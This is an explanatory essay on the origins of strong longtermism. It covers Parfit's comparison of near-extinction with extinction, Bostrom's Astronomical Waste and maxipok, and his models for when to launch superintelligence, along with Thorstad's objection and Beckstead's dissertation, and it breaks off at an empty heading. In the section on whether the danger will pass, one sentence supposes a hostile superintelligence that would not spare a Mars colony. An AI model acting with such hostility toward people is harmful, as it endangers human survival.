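# Astronomical Waste, Beckstead's Dissertation and the Origins of Strong Longtermism

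## Parfit on why extinction is worse than near-extinction

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, thousands, millions or even billions of years from now. Philosophers developed the main argument for it over about forty years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, because it would also end everything that might have come afterwards. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that the size of the possible future makes safety matter more than speed. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation set out the argument's assumptions and widened its aim from preventing extinction to shaping the whole course of the future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill then rebuilt the case in versions dating from 2019 to 2025.

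The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, which is higher than that of saving three people for certain. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. On a *person-affecting view*, by contrast, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. It is then no loss if a happy person never comes into existence, because there is nobody for whom this is worse.

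Parfit found problems with both total utilitarianism and person-affecting views. Total utilitarianism implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that however many people have excellent lives, it would be better if there were instead some much larger number of people with lives barely worth living. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, gives an example in which a million people at level 1,000 have a total of a billion units of well-being, while 100 billion people at level 1 have a hundred times as much. Person-affecting views have trouble with cases like Clare's. She can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait, but conceiving now is worse for nobody, because the child who lives to forty would otherwise never have existed.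 Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem.

### Three outcomes

On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

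Parfit's reason is that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people might still have almost all of civilization's possible history ahead of them. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history filled one day, Parfit writes, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. (Ten thousand years out of a billion comes to 0.86 seconds.)

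Parfit gives two reasons why losing humanity's future would be so bad, and they appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness. Parfit cites Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who ranked the destruction of mankind as the worst conceivable crime. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. For them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's favourite candidate for future progress was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

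Here is an illustration, with round numbers that are not Parfit's. Suppose 8 billion people are alive. The 99% war kills 7.92 billion of them, and going on to 100% kills another 80 million, about the population of Germany. Counting deaths alone, the gap between peace and near-extinction is 99 times the larger. Now suppose that 10 billion people would live in each century for a billion years. That is 10 million centuries and 10^17 lives. Once those lives count, the loss from going on to extinction is more than 12 million times the death toll of the 99% war. (Bostrom's estimates, which allow for the settlement of space, run far higher.)

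If a life that never happens counts as heavily as a death, about eighty years' worth of future people is enough to make the gap between near-extinction and extinction larger than the gap between peace and near-extinction. A future of a billion years explains why Parfit wrote "very much" greater. The ranking itself depends on the assumptions that lives which never happen count at all and that humanity would recover from near-extinction.

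Parfit's claim is also *axiological*, meaning that it ranks outcomes. To answer the *deontic* question of what anyone ought to do, one would also need to know how likely extinction is and how much a given effort would reduce the risk.

### The hinge of history

Late in life Parfit added a claim about timing, writing in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if we act wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes Parfit's practical conclusion from 2011, "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history," and traces the hinge idea back to a remark in the 1984 book and forward to a 2015 talk. In that talk, Parfit suggested that this may be the critical period in the history of the universe if no other intelligent life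 exists in the observable universe.

Parfit's comparison of the three outcomes holds in any century. His claim that the danger is concentrated in ours is separate and more doubtful. MacAskill notes that Parfit asserts it without argument in his books, though Parfit does give one argument in the talk, which is that a single asteroid can no longer kill everyone once people live on several planets. MacAskill defines the hinge of history as the time at which resources spent directly do the most expected good, and concludes that we are quite unlikely to be living at it.

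He also points out that less is at stake in preventing extinction if the danger never passes. On the illustration's numbers, a permanent one-in-ten chance of extinction per century leaves an expected future of about ten centuries, or 10^11 lives. That is only about 12 times the toll of the 99% war, so Parfit's claim that the difference is "very much greater" depends on the danger passing.

The argument also assumes that the future would be good. If future lives contained more misery than happiness, the utilitarian ground would instead count in favour of extinction. Parfit took up this question at the end of the 2011 work. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls the discussion brief and inconclusive, though it leans towards yes. Parfit (2017) was more hopeful in the third volume of *On What Matters*. He thought some of our successors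 might create worlds that would make even those who had suffered most glad that the universe exists, although nothing would justify the suffering.

### Do the survivors recover?

Suppose the full future is worth V, and the survivors' descendants achieve a fraction f of that value. The deaths themselves are negligible on this scale, so the gap between peace and near-extinction is (1 − f)V, and the gap between near-extinction and extinction is fV. Parfit's claim that the second gap is greater holds only if f is more than one half, and "very much greater" holds only if f is close to 1.

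Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in a 2025 chapter called *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, asked what standard economic models of population imply about recovery. They accept total utilitarian ethics but dispute the demographic assumptions. In these models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not the size of the whole economy. If a war killed half the people and destroyed half the capital (factories, machines and buildings), each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages would therefore stay the same, people would have as many children as they would have without the war, and the population would remain 50% below its old path permanently.

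If Parfit's war destroys 99% of the capital along with 99% of the people, f is 0.01. With the illustration's numbers, near-extinction then eliminates 9.9 × 10^16 future lives, and extinction eliminates a further 10^15. The gap between peace and near-extinction is therefore 99 times the gap between near-extinction and extinction, the same ratio as when counting deaths alone. A total utilitarian who trusts these models should side with common opinion against Parfit. Extinction still forfeits all 10^17 lives, but near-extinction is now almost as bad, and Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that preventing extinction is not *uniquely* valuable.

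The models give different results for a catastrophe that kills people but spares capital, such as a plague. If social norms fix family size, the shortfall lasts. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources cap the population, the survivors have more land each and raise more children, so the population returns to the cap, as Parfit's ranking requires. In the Barro–Becker model, where parents weigh children against their own consumption, scarce labour raises wages, which makes time spent on children more expensive. With the numbers Alexandrie and Eden chose, a loss of more than about 13% of the population grows over time. They present this only as something that could happen.

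Such models are probably not very reliable over ten million centuries, and the main question is whether something eventually caps the population. If something does, the 99% war only delays growth, since a population growing at 1% a year makes up a hundredfold shortfall in about 460 years. Without a cap, the shortfall can persist indefinitely. Fertility is below replacement in most high- and middle-income countries, which suggests that resources are not what limits population at present. They might one day become the limit if natural selection favours people who want large families.

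Parfit's other ground, the lost achievements, holds up better here. Eighty million people could still do mathematics and write novels. They would reach the highest achievements more slowly, and might never reach them if the war also destroyed the knowledge and institutions they needed, but a permanently smaller population would not by itself keep their civilization mediocre.

### Do missing lives count?

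In his paper on future people, Parfit describes an extinction that kills no one. Suppose everyone could live for a thousand years but would become unable to have children, and everyone accepted. History would end with them. Nothing bad would have happened, according to the principle that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. Parfit thought this principle was deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and that the outcome would likely be very much worse than one in which humanity continued.

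Jeff McMahan, who edited that paper after Parfit's death, defends a similar judgement in *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2024), and Roberts replies in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025). McMahan starts from Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that gives every living person the best possible life but makes them all infertile. He reasons that if taking the pill makes things worse, the explanation has to mention the people who would otherwise have had good lives.

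Roberts accepts that merely possible people matter morally, for their own sakes, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it, but denies that missing out on existence therefore counts against an outcome. On the "loss distinction thesis", a person's loss in an outcome has moral significance only if that person does or will exist in that outcome. The loss to a child hit by a car therefore counts, but the loss to a child who never exists does not. Other things equal, and with some restrictions, this makes extinction neither better nor worse than survival. Only the effects on people who exist then matter in comparing Parfit's three outcomes, so the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is again larger than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

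McMahan argues from parity that if a child's foreseeable misery counts against creating the child, as nearly everyone agrees, then foreseeable happiness should count in favour. Roberts answers that the misery occurs in a world where the child exists to suffer it, whereas the happiness is missed in a world where the child never exists. This answer is consistent, but it persuades only those who already find the loss distinction thesis attractive. Roberts more or less accepts this, and presents the thesis as a viable position that McMahan has not yet ruled out.

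A harder case for Roberts is a distant planet that we could populate with a great many happy people and a much smaller number of miserable ones. If only the misery counts, it seems we must leave the planet empty, and Roberts agrees that this sounds wrong. Roberts's answer is that populating the planet is permissible because each possible person, considered separately, faces a gamble with good odds. Yet Roberts still ranks the populated world as worse than the empty one. Humanity's own future will surely contain some miserable lives too, so the same reasoning seems to rank a painless extinction above survival, which is a serious problem for a view meant to be neutral about extinction.

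McMahan's view also faces a difficulty. According to Roberts, the 2024 paper ends in a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe, but if it is strong, people ought to have children far more often than most would accept. Beckstead's dissertation has further replies to person-affecting views.

### A judgement without a settled theory

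A complete theory of population would settle the dispute, but Parfit admitted in 1984 that he had failed to find one. He called it Theory X. It had to solve the Non-Identity Problem and avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Absurd Conclusion, on which the same mix of mostly excellent lives is very bad if everyone lives in one century and very good if the lives are spread over many. It also had to solve the Mere Addition Paradox, in which a series of apparently harmless steps, beginning with the addition of people whose lives are worth living, leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion.

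Lost happiness is one of the two grounds for Parfit's closing comparison, but the same book rejects the theory that the sum of happiness settles which outcome is best. His wording allows for this, because he reports that two very different groups would accept his ranking without saying that either has the right theory. Their agreement supports the ranking, but it does not include person-affecting theorists.

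Philosophers dispute whether Theory X exists. *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, recounts that several have tried to prove that nothing could meet all of Parfit's conditions, while others think some of the conditions are too strict. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Parfit's late work contains the parts Theory X needs. One is the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit used it to judge a million people at level 1,000 better off than 100 billion at level 1, because each person benefits so much more.

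Extinction is a fairly easy case for this principle. If the survivors' descendants would live about as well as people do now, survival gives far more total benefit without reducing the benefit each person gets. The principle is harder to apply when total and individual benefits conflict, and Parfit wrote that he could only start to compare them. He submitted the unfinished draft on January 1, 2017 and died the next day.

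### What most people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about common opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying.

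Some participants read a different version. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A "salience" version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a "utopia" version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who said their most important cause was reducing existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The table gives the share of participants who judged the gap between 80% and 100% to be the larger one.

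| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues attribute the answers to people focusing on the immediate victims and neglecting the long term. The results fit that explanation, although the sterilization result fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. The percentages leave out everyone who gave some other ranking, who made up 17% of the British participants and about a third of the students in the plain version.

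The utopia result is hard to interpret because that version both described a wonderful future and stated that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" after the 80% catastrophe. The plain version did not mention a recovery. Some of the people who disagreed with Parfit may simply have doubted that the survivors would rebuild, and on Alexandrie and Eden's models that doubt is reasonable.

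The same team ran the American and student replications, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison since. The closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found that between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight social priorities, below law and order and above transport. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions, barely changed the priority people gave to preventing extinction.

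## Bostrom's argument for safety over speed

Parfit ranked outcomes but left open what anyone should do about them. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, took up that practical question in a seven-page paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He asked what we lose by delaying the technology that would let our descendants settle other star systems. He concluded that the loss is enormous, because the stars are already burning and nobody is using most of their energy, but that a utilitarian should still care more about safety than speed.

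### The cost of a second's delay

The estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom takes to contain about 10^13 stars. Using advanced nanotechnology, a civilization could build a planet-sized computer around each star and run it at 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, so the number of simulated minds that could exist at once is

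10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that simulated people would count, Bostrom gives a biological version. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean over 10^13 fewer lives, more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth. Both versions assume that the lives would be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption because a civilization able to settle galaxies could presumably provide decent living conditions.

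So far, the argument seems to favour speed. An invention that brought settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and hardly any charity could do as much good. People who value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness should also accept this reasoning, provided they don't value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks these conditions can be relaxed somewhat.

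### Why safety comes first

Bostrom compares the loss from delaying settlement with the risk that it never happens. Suppose the galaxies stay usable for a billion years and produce value at a steady rate. A one-year delay loses a billionth of the total value. One percentage point of existential risk reduces the expected value by a hundredth of that total, as much as a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. (Bostrom writes "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions.) Realistically, we could cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, so reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

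The preference for safety over speed comes from the length of the future, not from the figure of 10^38. With 10^23 people instead, reducing risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10 million years, because the size of the population affects the value of safety and speed equally. The huge totals matter when comparing either goal with ordinary charity.

Bostrom slightly overstates the result when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs an effect on its timing. On his figures, a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk is worth about as much as settling nine hours sooner. He also needs the premise, which is very likely true, that the effort it takes to gain a year could reduce existential risk by more than a billionth. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that advancing all human progress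 by one year might take the entire effort of everyone alive for a year.

The entry on *Astronomical waste* at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a second estimate that also favors safety over speed. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so its resources probably decay by no more than about one part in 10 billion each year. A decade of delay therefore loses around a billionth of what is attainable. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe during that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

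The same entry records a change in how people use Bostrom's phrase. In his paper, "astronomical waste" meant the loss from delay. Many later writers use it for the loss from extinction, which nearly reverses his emphasis, since he argued that the loss from delay matters less. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the newer meaning.

### Testing the assumption of steady value

The figure of 10 million years assumes that value is spread evenly over the billion years. Ord's work allows a test of this. He draws the future as a curve showing how much value humanity produces at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Speeding up development by *d* years, without changing the path, shifts the curve to the left. Humanity skips *d* years at today's level and, if the end date stays fixed, gains *d* years at the final level. The benefit is therefore

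*d* × (final level − present level).

Raising the chance of survival by some proportion adds that proportion of the whole area, which is the average level times the length of the future. If the future is mostly a long plateau far above today's level, speeding up adds more only when the head start *d*, divided by humanity's remaining lifespan, exceeds the proportional gain in survival. For a species with a million years left, a year's head start is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

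Bostrom's conclusion could change if value were spread unevenly over time, but only if the unevenness were extreme. As Ord notes, in Bostrom's case earlier settlement does not change when the stars burn out, so the gain from starting sooner depends on how much value is produced per year at the end. If that rate were a million times the average, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth only ten years of delay, and speed would become a serious rival to safety. But a peak that high could last at most a thousand years of the billion, because by then it would account for all the future's value.

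Whether faster progress helps also depends on what sets humanity's end date. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought, Ord points out that if humanity eventually invents something that destroys it, inventing everything a year earlier brings the destruction a year closer. Humanity then loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving: the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. Speeding up still helps if the Sun or an asteroid sets the end date, but if nuclear war or exhausted resources set it, delay does no overall harm and may even help, which makes Bostrom's case for safety stronger than he claimed.

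Ord allows an exception for dangers that depend on how many years pass, because a civilization that advances faster might spend fewer years exposed to them. Speed would then be valuable because it reduces existential risk, which is the goal Bostrom already recommends.

### Maxipok

In 2003, Bostrom condensed his advice to utilitarians into the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He had coined the word *maxipok* the year before as a rule of thumb for moral action: maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids "existential disaster". He did not use the word in 2003. The better-known version of the rule is in Bostrom (2012), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which *Global Policy* printed in 2013. That paper defines an "OK outcome" as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, and it explicitly applies the rule to "impersonal" moral action, taken out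 of concern for humankind as a whole.

Both versions of maxipok are weaker than the 2003 maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", which for a standard utilitarian replaces the instruction to maximize total well-being. Maxipok is a guide to priorities for people who may also have other moral aims, and Bostrom denies that it is an absolute principle.

An outcome can be terrible and still count as OK, as Parfit's war that kills 99% of people would if the survivors fully recovered. Some futures without extinction are not OK, such as one in which humanity permanently stagnates. Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case of every action is that the world is about to end. Under maximin, we would therefore choose whatever is best on that assumption, which Bostrom remarks would mean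 that we ought all to start partying.

The later paper also gives a lower estimate of what is at stake. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives without any space travel or simulated minds. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that the maxipok rule is too narrow, since we might also improve futures that avoid catastrophe.

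### People alive today

The argument so far counts people who may never exist, but the last part of Bostrom's 2003 paper addresses utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who think extinction is bad only because of what it does to actual people. His answer to them depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies.

Suppose that only effects on existing people matter, and that none of them could live long enough to benefit from space colonization. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He considers this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would still be very important, but someone well placed to fight malaria might do more good that way.

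Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of sufficient life extension below about 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasting. A person who survived long enough might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded mental powers. Extra money adds little to the well-being of someone as rich as Bill Gates, but it is unclear whether the value of extra years and abilities would diminish in the same way. If it would not, even a 1% chance of such a life has an astronomical expected value for people alive today.

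This gives the person-affecting utilitarian strong reasons both to prevent extinction and to hurry, since people alive today gain nothing from a safe future that arrives after they die. Bostrom says that such a utilitarian has to weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when they conflict.

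### The timing of superintelligence

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to this trade-off with numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers when to launch artificial intelligence far more capable than people, counting only the interests of those who already exist, and compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability *x* that everyone dies, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. This threshold depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch, and would fall to 33% if they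 had only 60 years left.

The model is based only on averages. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die, in which case the model would justify killing 96% of humanity with certainty so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, so life expectancy alone cannot determine the right choice, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

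A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. With an initial risk of 20%, Bostrom's formula recommends launching at once if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to be worthwhile. The best delay is about eight months if research removes 10% a year, 2.6 years at 50%, and 1.3 years at 90%. The delay is shorter at 90% than at 50% because faster research removes most of the risk sooner. Much longer delays are best only when the risk starts very high and progress is neither fast nor negligible.

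Bostrom then adds discounting, risk aversion and improvements in the quality of life, which change the delays but not the overall pattern. He also supposes that safety research would go fastest once researchers could study the finished system. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry. If doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, longer delays would make sense.

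Under the second model, waiting another year at a 20% risk is worthwhile only if the year reduces the risk by about two percentage points. For the total utilitarian in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), a reduction of one billionth would be enough.

Bostrom still cites the 2003 paper as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse that perspective too, but left it for future work that might never get done. He told readers of the paper on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads *Optimal Timing* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular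 policy, but a slogan that begins with "swift" encourages Häggström's reading.

### Thorstad's objection

The total utilitarian's argument has a different weakness in assuming that humanity will enjoy the billion years if it survives now. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, and asks what follows if the danger continues.

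Suppose that each century of civilization is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If only the centuries it survives count, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The gain doesn't depend on *r* because, when the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

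With *r* at 20%, the future is worth 4*v*. Halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5*v*, and eliminating it raises it to 5*v*, so even perfect safety for a hundred years adds only the value of one more century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, adds 0.05*v*, or five years of civilization, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

Lasting protection helps less than one might expect. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10% is worth only five-ninths of *v*, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45*v*. Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilization spreading through space in all directions, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 60.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century, but about 75 million *v* when it is 0.2%. People who think extinction is likely therefore have less reason to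 regard preventing it as astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

Bostrom's simulated minds would be a problem for the conclusion that safety has modest value. By his figures, the Sun alone could support 10^25 of them, about 10^15 times the number of people alive today. If humanity could build them within two centuries, making humanity one percentage point safer now would be worth about 30 trillion times as much as the present century, even with a permanent 20% risk. Thorstad's algebra limits how long the future is likely to last, but the conclusion also requires that civilization not become vastly larger soon.

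### Will the danger pass?

The usual reply to Thorstad is the one Parfit relied on, that we are living through an unusually dangerous period and risk will fall sharply if we survive it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, and agrees that it could rescue the argument. If the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

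*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*,

where *S* is the value of the safe future. The first term is never more than *v*, so a large value has to come from the second. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
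| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

For the formula to give Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, a risk of 20% this century would have to fall to one in ten million per century afterwards, which is two million times lower.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how that would make us safe. Greater unity between nations, for example, would give governments more reason to prevent extinction, but India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many citizens to protect as either has now.

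A second argument comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who modelled a society that spends more on safety as it gets richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about the risk blame new technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but countries have a strong incentive to leave the protection of humanity to others.

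Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. An engineered disease could travel by spaceship, and a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars. Spreading to other stars might offer real protection because of the distance between them, but only after many millennia.

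Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a significant omission, because Bostrom hopes superintelligence will also protect humanity from other threats to its survival.

An argument from expected value also doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis to be probable. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the danger will end as quickly and completely as Bostrom's figure requires, one percentage point of safety is still worth a delay of about 100,000 years. Thorstad would therefore have to show that such a future is extremely unlikely, not merely that the arguments for it are weak.

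## Beckstead's case for shaping the long-term trajectory

Bostrom wrote mainly for utilitarians and told them to minimize existential risk. In his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) concluded that the argument needs only four assumptions weaker than utilitarianism, and that the target should be wider than existential risk. He published a shorter version of the argument in 2019.

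Beckstead's main thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. His argument has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would shape that future, in expectation, to a degree that is not ridiculously small.
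4. If the future is that valuable and we can shape it that much, then what matters most is doing what is best for our descendants' general trajectory.
5. Therefore, that is what matters most.

Making the future one millionth better counts as "not ridiculously small". "Humanity" includes any valuable successors we might have, even those of other species.

The thesis is only about good and bad consequences. Beckstead leaves open whose duty it is to look after the far future, how much the present generation must sacrifice for it, and how that concern compares with special obligations or justice. He is also describing priorities for the world as a whole, which might differ from the best thing for one person to do. He does not want everyone to think about the far future all the time, because simple rules may work better, just as a financial trader may earn more by following such rules than by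 calculating the expected return on every trade. He says he does not have "great confidence" in the thesis, but he thinks most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should.

### Four assumptions

Beckstead estimates the value of the future by dividing history into long periods, such as centuries, scoring how well each one goes, and adding up the scores. The method is approximate, but it doesn't require a theory of what makes a period go well, so someone who cares about science and art can use it as easily as someone who cares only about happiness.

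The most important assumption is *Period Independence*, the claim that how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods, leaving aside causal effects between periods. This rules out the view that another good century matters less once there have been many of them. It also rules out judging history by its average quality, or by whether things keep improving.

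Beckstead uses a case called Our Surprising History to argue against the view that extra good periods have diminishing value. World leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth its cost. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by an earlier people, who were numerous, had wonderful lives, and now inhabit an unreachable region of spacetime. The leaders conclude that the system is much less important than they thought, because the universe has already contained so much value. Their conclusion seems unreasonable, but it follows from the diminishing-value view.

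People who care about the overall shape of history may still object. Beckstead replies that some of their concerns favour survival, since humanity's greatest achievements probably lie ahead. Other concerns, such as equality between periods, don't clearly count for or against survival because the effects are too hard to predict.

*Additionality* means that a period in which people live good lives in a well-organized society is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. It rules out strict person-affecting views, which give no weight to the happiness of people who might never exist.

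*Temporal Impartiality* means that the value of a period does not depend on its date. Many economists reject this and give later benefits less weight simply because they are later. Beckstead borrows a case from Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury would count as over a hundred times worse than the same injury a century later.

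The last assumption, *Risk Neutrality*, is that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. It rules out ignoring small probabilities or giving extra weight to certainty.

These assumptions don't commit anyone to the Repugnant Conclusion. On a *critical-level* view, for example, a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some threshold above zero, so adding centuries of lives barely worth living would make history worse. Beckstead admits that critical-level views have implausible implications of their own, but they show that someone can reject total utilitarianism and still accept his argument.

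### Ten billion expected years

Beckstead thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that civilization lasts another billion years below 1%. If it does last that long, he gives at least a further 1% chance that our descendants settle other star systems and survive until the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. The expected length of the future is then at least

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

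Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Making the present century go twice as well would add the value of one century. If future centuries go about as well as this one, the reduction in risk is worth 100 times as much.

A reduction of that size seems achievable. The chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth in a given century is about one in a million, and astronomers have already removed much of that danger by tracking nearly all the large asteroids nearby.

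However, almost all of the 10 billion years come from the possibility of settling space. A 1% chance of surviving a billion years on Earth is worth only 10 million expected years. Without space settlement, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would add just ten expected years, and doubling the value of the present century would be ten times better. Beckstead's figures also depend on extinction risk becoming very low. Thorstad doubts that it will, but Beckstead, like Parfit, expects space settlement to make it that low.

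### Speed and trajectory

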